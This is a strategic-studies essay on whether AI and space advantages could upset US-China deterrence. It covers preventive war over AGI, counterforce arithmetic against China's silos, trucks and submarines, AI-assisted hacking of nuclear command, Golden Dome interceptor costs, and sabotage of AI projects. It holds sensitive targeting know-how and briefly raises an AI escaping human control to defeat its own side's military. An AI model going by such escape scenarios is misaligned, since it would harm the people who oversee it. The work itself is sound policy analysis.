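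The short life of the edge, which the sceptic counts against it, also makes it less frightening to China and a preventive attack less likely. Suppose that China expects its chance of winning a war over Taiwan to fall from 60 percent to 30 percent for three years and then recover. It could wait out those years rather than attack first, unless it expected the United States to do something irreversible in that time. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) makes a similar argument about AI, that rivals who expect to catch up need reassurance only until they do.

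An American edge that depends on satellites creates a more immediate danger, because it gives China a strong reason to attack them at the start of a war. In the salvo example, the American fleet with six shots per ship destroys the Chinese fleet by firing 60 accurate missiles. If China first blinded enough satellites to make half the missiles miss, the Chinese fleet could stop the remaining 30.

American commanders have the same incentive. Admiral Paparo, quoted in the CSIS report, has called for ways to "blind, to deceive, and to destroy" an enemy's ability to see. If both countries expect to fight much better with their own satellites working and the other side's disabled, each may worry in a crisis about waiting too long. Pre-emption is then a greater risk than preventive war, because a government only has to believe that the other is about to act, not that its own country is in long-term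 decline.

Large satellite networks such as Starlink reduce China's temptation to strike first, because it would gain little by disabling 100 satellites out of 10,000. The few expensive reconnaissance satellites are still inviting targets.

### Whether AI makes preventive war likely

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) assessed how likely states are to fight over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at a broad range of tasks. They considered three scenarios and concluded that war was unlikely in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. If so, the country in the lead, currently the United States, would be the more likely attacker.

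A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has the same main finding. Jack Clark quotes from it in his newsletter, in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025). The risk depends on four things:

1. how large and fast leaders expect the shift in power to be;
2. whether an attack would work;
3. what an attack would cost;
4. whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway.

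Present evidence mostly weighs against an American attack on Chinese AI. The American lead in models is a few months, and militaries take much longer than that to put models to use. Bombing data centres would reduce China's computing power, but it would not remove the open models that people around the world have already downloaded. An attack could also start a war with a nuclear power. The belief that conflict is inevitable is harder to assess, and politicians in both countries could strengthen it.

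Delaney is more pessimistic and sees a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, mainly because states cannot make binding promises about how they will use it. The disagreement is largely about how sudden and lasting the advantage would be. Clark notes that leaders may feel they have time to catch up if AI keeps spreading fairly slowly through economies and armed forces. They might not feel that way if AI began improving itself very quickly.

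Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter more than what it can do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise about a sudden breakthrough, in which participants who thought that AGI favoured the first country to get it recommended a more aggressive response. Participants in an exercise do not have to live with the results, so this is only weak evidence about real governments. But it gives some support to Clark's worry that persuading politicians of AI's enormous power could make them more willing to attack.

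Chinese leaders may not share that belief. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reports that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. It also predicts that China will monitor American AI closely, so opinions there could change. Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, learn their methods through spying, and then put the technology to use faster. Under that plan, China would gain little from bombing American laboratories, because it would be copying their work.

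AI might also make commanders less sure of any complicated attack. Fearon points out that if hackers may have got into a military's systems, its officers cannot know whether their weapons will work. He thinks this could make war slightly less likely. But the effect depends on officers suspecting a break-in, and the best break-ins raise no suspicion. Rendall and colleagues consider a case in which one side enters a confrontation without knowing that its networks are already compromised. Both governments might then expect to win.

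### Showing restraint

The United States could try to convince China that it would not use a lead to threaten the country's survival. Patell and Guest explain that promises alone would not be enough. A government might keep a promise to protect its reputation, then break it once AI had made the government so powerful that its reputation hardly mattered. A new president might also have different aims. They therefore look for costly signals, which a government with aggressive plans would be reluctant to send, and for "foreclosure guarantees", which would make an attack difficult or impossible even if Washington changed its mind.

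Some of their proposals would write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern a model's behaviour. Others would change who in the government can use a powerful model and how. Chinese officials could not easily check whether a secret military version followed the same rules. Patell and Guest accept that full reassurance would be very hard if China were certain that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power. They think reassurance is more feasible while China is unsure, because a modest increase in confidence might be enough to prevent an attack.

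Formal agreements face a similar problem. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, argues that reliable verification is nearly impossible because governments can easily hide or falsify software and training data. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about verifying an agreement on superintelligence, since they expect a project to build it to look quite different from civilian AI. Inspectors might be able to count very large data centres, but they would learn little from that about the software in a missile or a drone.

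Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each great power would deter the others from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage their projects. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects to great powers threatening to attack each other to control AI, and recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. The threat of sabotage could stop a reckless project, but it would require both countries to keep preparing the attacks that each fears.

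Resilience requires less trust in a rival. RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy would have the United States prepare to withstand attacks and counter new AI weapons, whether or not it wins the AI race. Spreading AI work over many well-protected data centres would give China less to gain from attacking any one of them. Mueller warns that such protection is expensive and conflicts with some forms of reassurance. A rival may see it as a sign that the country is preparing to attack.

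The choice of weapons around Taiwan is a more practical signal. Submarines, hidden launchers and spare satellites would help the United States keep fighting after a Chinese first strike. Large numbers of missiles on exposed airfields would be most useful if the United States fired them before China could destroy them, so Chinese planners would have more reason to expect an early attack and to strike those airfields first. American commanders could also plan to sink the invasion fleet at sea without attacking its ports. That would lower the risk of a wider war, but it would give them only a few hours to hit ships that might have spent days loading.

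## Whether AI and space could disarm China's nuclear forces

Even if American forces sank an entire invasion fleet, China would still have nuclear missiles that can reach American cities. China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. But the Pentagon judged in 2024 that China would probably consider using them first if defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened the Communist Party's survival, as Kristensen, Korda and colleagues note in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026).

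A government that is losing a conventional war can threaten to use nuclear weapons, much as a bidder in Fearon's auction can raise its bid. That threat limits what any edge in submarines, satellites or AI can achieve. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, gave an example in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit careers organisation. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength, yet they have had little success in making it do things it strongly opposes.

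An American edge would be fully decisive only if it removed China's ability to retaliate. That ability rests on a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and hit back. A disarming strike would aim to destroy those weapons before China could use them. Denial doesn't require a disarming strike, because Chinese leaders could lose an invasion fleet and stay in power, but it does require them to believe they could stay in power after such a loss.

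### China's arsenal

Kristensen and colleagues, who track nuclear forces for the Federation of American Scientists, estimate that China has about 620 warheads. The table summarizes their *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026). An ICBM is an intercontinental ballistic missile, which can reach the United States from China.

| Force | Launchers | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs in silos | 343 | 221 |
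| ICBMs on trucks | 132 | 188 |
| DF-26 regional missiles on trucks | 300 | 100 |
| Missiles on six submarines | 72 | 72 |
| Bombers | 20 | 20 |
| Warheads for missiles not yet in service | | 19 |

China has been building 350 new silos since 2020, most of them in three desert fields in the north, so it has more silos than warheads to put in them. The Pentagon says more than 100 of the silos now hold missiles. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several satellite companies and saw no widespread loading, although China may have loaded missiles when no satellite was taking pictures.

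The Pentagon estimated China's stockpile in the low 200s of warheads in 2020 and the low 600s in 2024, and expects more than 1,000 by 2030. Such forecasts have been badly wrong before. In 1984 American military intelligence projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, about four times the Pentagon's estimate for 2020. The Pentagon once projected 1,500 warheads by 2035 but has since dropped that figure, and even that many would be less than half the current American stockpile.

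In peacetime, China probably keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, away from the missiles, so a surprise attack would work best then. But a war over Taiwan would probably follow weeks of rising tension, which would give China time to fit the warheads and move its missile trucks into mountain tunnels.

### Why 99 percent is not enough

If a disarming strike destroyed 99 percent of 600 Chinese warheads, six would survive. Most of China's warheads probably have a yield of about 425 kilotons, nearly 30 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, so six of them could kill millions of people.

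If each of China's 600 warheads had an independent 1 percent chance of surviving, the chance that none survived would be 0.99<sup>600</sup>, or about 1 in 400. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.98 percent chance of destroying each one. About 480 of the 600 are on missiles that can reach at least part of the United States. Most of the others threaten places such as Guam and Japan.

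Real failures would also come in clusters. One missed submarine would leave 12 warheads, and one undiscovered tunnel might shelter a dozen trucks.

A missile shield could stop some of the warheads that survived the strike. If the strike destroyed 95 percent of the warheads and the shield stopped 90 percent of the remaining 30, three would get through. Chinese planners might therefore worry about even a shield that could never stop a full attack.

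Strategists disagree about whether a strike that left China with some nuclear weapons would have any value. According to Winter-Levy and Lalwani, most academics think that destroying 90 percent of an arsenal means little if the remaining 10 percent can still devastate the attacker. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. That view holds in a war that has already become nuclear, but it is a much weaker reason to start a nuclear war, because a president would be choosing to risk those two cities.

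The president would also have to trust a plan that nobody had tested. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that gave locations for all of China's nuclear weapons and rated them as completely certain.

### Finding the launchers and submarines

Silos don't move, so destroying them depends mainly on accuracy. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in a 2017 article, "The New Era of Counterforce", that better accuracy and sensors had made nuclear forces much more vulnerable. They calculated that one warhead from an American submarine had a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and an 80 percent chance by 2017.

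If each warhead had an 80 percent chance of destroying a silo, two warheads per silo would destroy 96 percent of them. Attacking China's 320 new desert silos this way would take 640 warheads and leave about 13 silos. Using three warheads per silo would leave only two or three, but would take 960 warheads, more than half of the roughly 1,700 that the United States has deployed. The United States might have to hit empty silos too, unless its spies knew which ones held missiles.

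Greater accuracy could also weaken the moral barrier to an attack. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) draws on Lieber and Press to argue that very accurate weapons could be small enough to cause little fallout, so a strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions.

China could launch the silo missiles before the attack arrived. It probably has five early-warning satellites, and it test-fired several ICBMs in quick succession in December 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*. Pimpale notes that a submarine missile on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, leaving little time to react. But China put the silo fields deep inland, so most such missiles would have to fly farther.

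Trucks are harder to hit because they can move while a missile is in flight. If a launcher drives at 60 kilometres an hour and an American missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the launcher could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of where it started. If one warhead destroys any truck within 5 kilometres, covering that circle would take about 36 warheads (30² / 5²). Doing so for all 132 trucks with ICBMs would take about 4,750, more than the United States owns. If the attacker could correct its aim until five minutes before impact, one warhead per truck might be enough, since each truck could then drive only another 5 kilometres. Roads and mountains would shrink the circle, but the number of warheads needed would still depend heavily on tracking.

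AI could help a great deal in finding China's nuclear launchers. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so programmers have plenty of pictures to train software on. Winter-Levy thinks AI could dramatically reduce the area an attacker has to search and bomb.

China has cheap ways to undo much of this progress. It can hang netting over roads, build decoys, drive its missile launchers at night or under cloud, and attack satellites in a crisis to create gaps in their coverage. None of this requires AI as good as America's. The Iran war is also a reason for caution, because Iran kept firing missiles until the ceasefire even though American and Israeli aircraft had far more freedom there than they would have over China.

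Submarines are usually the safest place for nuclear weapons, because radar hardly penetrates seawater and the ocean is vast and noisy. China's six nuclear-armed submarines may be an exception. By one estimate, the first boats of their class were about a hundred times louder than the quietest American and Russian ones. On 8 March 2026, satellite pictures showed all six in port or at a shipyard.

In a war, China would probably keep its ballistic missile submarines in the South China Sea or the Bohai Sea, protected by its own ships and aircraft. Their missiles can't reach the continental United States from the South China Sea, and can reach only its northwest from the Bohai Sea.

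Pimpale suggests that satellites could also expose submarines in the open ocean. Radar might pick up a moving submarine's surface wake, and lasers might detect one up to 200 metres down in clear weather. Neither would track a submarine continuously, so underwater drones would have to follow it. Winter-Levy doubts that this would work across an ocean. Such drones have little endurance and cannot easily communicate without being detected, and an opponent can mislead them by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. He cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for at least 20 years.

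That forecast is more reassuring for Washington than for Beijing, whose submarines are noisier and have fewer places to hide. China's ability to retaliate probably depends more on its missile trucks, tunnels and silos than on its submarines.

### Disabling the command network

An attacker could also try to block the order to retaliate. AI might help hackers blind early-warning systems, corrupt messages or delay a decision while missiles were in the air. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to affect nuclear command. The models AISI tested in December 2026 are much better at hacking than earlier ones.

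China may be more exposed than some other nuclear powers because the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party's top military body, keeps tight control of the weapons. In an April 2026 national report, the government called its command process "lean and efficient". A short chain of command has fewer links that can fail, but the failure of any one is more serious.

The attacker would have to disable the backups too. Some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground, which could survive a direct nuclear hit. These countries also keep separate networks that use different frequencies and software, and some equipment that isn't digital. Hackers couldn't rehearse on the real network without risking discovery, and China might interpret a break-in as the start of an attack.

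Cutting China's leaders off from their nuclear forces might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. The Soviet Union built a system, known as Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. If Beijing feared that hackers could block its orders, it could authorise officers in advance to launch without them. That would make a disarming strike less likely to work, but it would also raise the risk of an unauthorised launch.

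A country can add to the danger by using AI in its own nuclear command system, because hackers could then attack the AI. SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute that studies weapons and conflict, says it is increasingly uncertain how much countries use AI this way.

### Golden Dome

President Trump ordered a national missile shield, soon named Golden Dome, in January 2025. Its most ambitious part would put interceptors in orbit to ram enemy missiles during the boost phase, the few minutes when their engines are burning. A missile is easy to see then and hasn't yet released its warheads and decoys. The United States leads the world in launching satellites, so its edge in space might seem most likely to threaten China's deterrent through these interceptors.

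The difficulty is that satellites in low orbit can't stay over China. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, calculate how many a shield would need. An interceptor can reach a missile only if

distance ≤ interceptor speed × (burn time − decision time)

They estimate that the missiles in China's desert silos burn for about 190 seconds. Their middle case for decision time, which includes detecting the launch, is 30 seconds, so an interceptor would have about 160 seconds to fly. At 4 kilometres a second, the speed they consider most feasible, it could travel about 640 kilometres.

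A circle of that radius covers about 1.3 million square kilometres. The satellites would be spread over about 344 million square kilometres, the part of the Earth between the latitude of China's northernmost silo field and the same latitude in the Southern Hemisphere, so only about one in 268 would be close enough at any moment. The United States would need about 29,000 satellites to have one in range for each of the 110 silos in the field at Hami. The table gives the same simplified calculation for other cases.

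| Case | Interceptor's reach | Share in range | Satellites needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated Chinese missile, feasible interceptor | 640 km | 1 in 268 | 29,000 |
| Chinese missile that burns for 100 seconds | 280 km | 1 in 1,400 | 154,000 |
| Estimated Chinese missile, interceptor twice as fast, 15-second decision | 1,400 km | 1 in 56 | 6,100 |

Each figure assumes one shot per missile and would double for two. The last case is very optimistic, because fast interceptors are heavy and a 15-second limit would leave people almost no time to decide whether to fire. An automated system might attack a peaceful space launch.

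Air drag and breakdowns would remove about a fifth of the 29,000 satellites every year. Replacing them would take nearly 6,000 new satellites a year, while American companies launched 3,719 payloads of all kinds in 2025. Stein and colleagues use a price of $1.3 million per interceptor, which they consider unrealistically low. At that price, the first 29,000 would cost about $38 billion, excluding launch. At $12 million each, a figure they derive from an industry proposal, they would cost about $350 billion.

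The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that a missile defense system like the one Trump ordered would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with orbital interceptors accounting for 60 percent of that. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, CBO's design has 7,800 of these interceptors but could engage only ten missiles at once. The interceptors would therefore cost about $72 billion for each missile they could engage at once, and China could build another missile for a tiny fraction of that.

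CBO had to guess at Golden Dome's design because the Pentagon refused to brief it. Tom Karako, a missile defence expert at CSIS, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that CBO doesn't know what the system will cost and, to its credit, admits it. *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that estimates by Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute run from $250 billion to $2.4 trillion. It also quotes CBO's conclusion that the design it assumed could not "fully counter a large attack" by Russia or China.

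The Pentagon's current plan is smaller. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, puts its cost at $185 billion over ten years. In September 2026 he said the priority was to stop an attack by a rogue state or a surprise attack on American leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first stage, due by 2028, would connect existing defences, and newer technology would follow by 2035. Twelve companies have passed ground tests for the orbital interceptors, and flight tests begin in 2027. MeriTalk reported that it was unclear whether the final design would include these interceptors.

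Funding for Golden Dome is also uncertain. The Senate majority leader said in September that a second large payment was unlikely. The programme's deputy director said in November that work was continuing with money the Pentagon had already committed, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). A former Pentagon official has warned that the project may not last beyond Trump's presidency, partly because it is associated with him (Waterman 2026, *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*).

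China would only have to defeat the satellites near its missiles at launch. In the first case in the table, about 110 of the 29,000 satellites are near Hami at any moment. China could destroy or dazzle those, or use them up by launching cheap rockets without warheads, and then fire its nuclear missiles through the gap.

China could also build missiles that burn out faster. The physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1990 that a 100-second burn was possible with a missile only 5 percent heavier. Warheads with their own small engines could separate earlier, so that one interceptor couldn't destroy them all. A shield against ballistic missiles wouldn't stop a nuclear torpedo or a bomb hidden in a ship.

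### Could a large AI lead change this?

Pimpale accepts that missile defence has cost more than attack, but thinks AI could reverse this by the mid-2030s. If an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile $1 million, the defender runs out of money first. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million for a missile, the defender can afford as many interceptors as it needs. A country with a large AI lead could then also pay for the satellites and underwater drones to find hidden weapons.

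The argument depends on how much of a weapon's cost is mental work. Pimpale looked at the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales take another 21 to 22 percent. The remaining 31 to 51 percent goes to making and launching the products.

On those figures, AI that did all the research and office work for free would make the products two to three times cheaper. A tenfold saving would also require cutting production costs by about 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale replies that production includes a lot of office work, and that engineering and testing account for most of the price of many parts. A device that helps satellites find their orientation can cost more than $100,000, although its materials may be worth only a few thousand. That makes savings beyond threefold plausible, but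 the companies would still need factories, materials and test flights.

Even a tenfold saving would only cut CBO's figure of $72 billion per missile to about $7 billion. The United States would also have to keep its lead in AI, because similar AI would make China's weapons cheaper too. China's best models are currently only months behind, and a missile shield would take years to build.

For a related reason, Winter-Levy and Lalwani think nuclear deterrence will probably survive. In their view, it depends on whether AI gives one country new abilities faster than the other can respond. China would see thousands of interceptors going into orbit and could start building decoys and trucks. The attacker would also have to succeed against every part of the arsenal at once, because China needs only a few surviving weapons to deter an attack.

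They are less confident about a sudden leap in AI. China would see no sign of better software for analysing existing satellite data, so the United States might learn to track Chinese trucks before Beijing knew they were vulnerable. Testing the software and planning an attack would still take time, and Winter-Levy expects political and ethical limits to last longer than technical ones. But this route is more worrying than Pimpale's huge building projects because it requires the least new hardware.

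Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the stronger case for the next several years. Pimpale's case improves if AI progress speeds up sharply and China can't copy it. Both sides agree that fear of a disarming strike could do harm long before anyone could carry one out. A country that doubts its nuclear weapons will survive may build more of them, put them on higher alert or let junior officers launch them.

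### When a conventional war looks like a disarming strike

In a war over Taiwan, the United States would want to do many things that are also first steps in a disarming strike. To protect its aircraft carriers and Guam, it would look for DF-26 launchers. The DF-26 can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and Kristensen and colleagues estimate that about a third of the launchers have a nuclear role. Software that found the launchers for defense would also find them for a disarming strike. American submarines hunting Chinese warships might sink one of China's ballistic missile submarines by mistake.

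Chinese officials have said privately that they reserve the right to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks their nuclear forces with conventional ones. If China lost a radar, a satellite link and several DF-26 missiles, Beijing might have to decide within minutes whether the attacks were part of the fight for Taiwan or the start of an attempt to disarm its nuclear forces. Better American AI and satellites would give it more reason to fear a disarming attack.

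The growth of China's arsenal could reduce this danger, because leaders who are confident that hundreds of warheads would survive can wait in a crisis to find out what is happening. But it also gives Beijing more ways to threaten its neighbours.

### The Manhattan Trap

Some Americans want to race to superintelligence because they expect it to overcome even nuclear deterrence. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that anyone who believes this should oppose the race. One reason they give is the risk of an early Chinese attack. China might gamble that a limited strike on data centres would not escalate, because neither side wants a nuclear war.

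Winning would bring two further dangers. An AI that could defeat China's military could probably defeat America's as well if people lost control of it, and a race would leave less time to learn how to control it. The few people in charge of such an AI would also have enormous power over their own country, which could make a coup much easier.

Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma. Suppose each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each would rather hold back if the other does. If q is the chance that China holds back, the United States gets an average of 10q points by holding back and 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, by racing. Holding back is better if q is more than one in nine.

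The conclusion depends on those payoffs. If a country that raced alone got 9 points instead of 2, the United States would do better to hold back only if it were more than 50 percent sure that China would too. If it got 12, racing would be better whatever China did. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers make such a high payoff unrealistic, but a leader who was confident of controlling the AI and unworried about having more power might disagree.

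Katzke and Futerman's argument also applies only to a race for overwhelming superiority. If AI spreads gradually and never overcomes nuclear deterrence, the United States avoids the trap they describe but doesn't gain that superiority. They say the United States can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Better software for finding landing craft doesn't threaten China's survival, although software for finding nuclear launchers might.

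### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, accepts that a bid for AI dominance would frighten rivals, and tries to use that fear to create stability. Under its plan for mutual assured AI malfunction, rivals would deter such a bid by threatening sabotage. They could start with spying and hidden cyberattacks that ruin a training run, then attack power supplies, and finally bomb data centres. It also suggests building the data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

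The plan is weaker than nuclear deterrence. Sabotage is harder to recognise than a nuclear strike, because engineers may not know whether sabotage or a bug made a training run fail. Nuclear retaliation is also so destructive that a few surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack, while sabotage might delay a project by only a few weeks. The United States has dozens of very large data centres, and damaging one wouldn't erase copies of a model stored elsewhere.

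The hardest part of sabotage is timing. Pimpale, who lists it among the options for a country that is falling behind, warns that sabotage would work only if the country acted early, before the leading country had trained a powerful enough model. But at that stage nobody could be sure that the project was dangerous, so a government would have to risk war with a nuclear power on the basis of a forecast.

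Supporters can answer that governments will be tempted to sabotage threatening projects with or without a written plan, and that agreed limits would be safer than improvising in a crisis. That is a good reason for the two governments to tell each other which projects and attacks they would consider intolerable. But it doesn't show that either would believe the other's threat to bomb a data centre, since the attacker would also risk nuclear retaliation.
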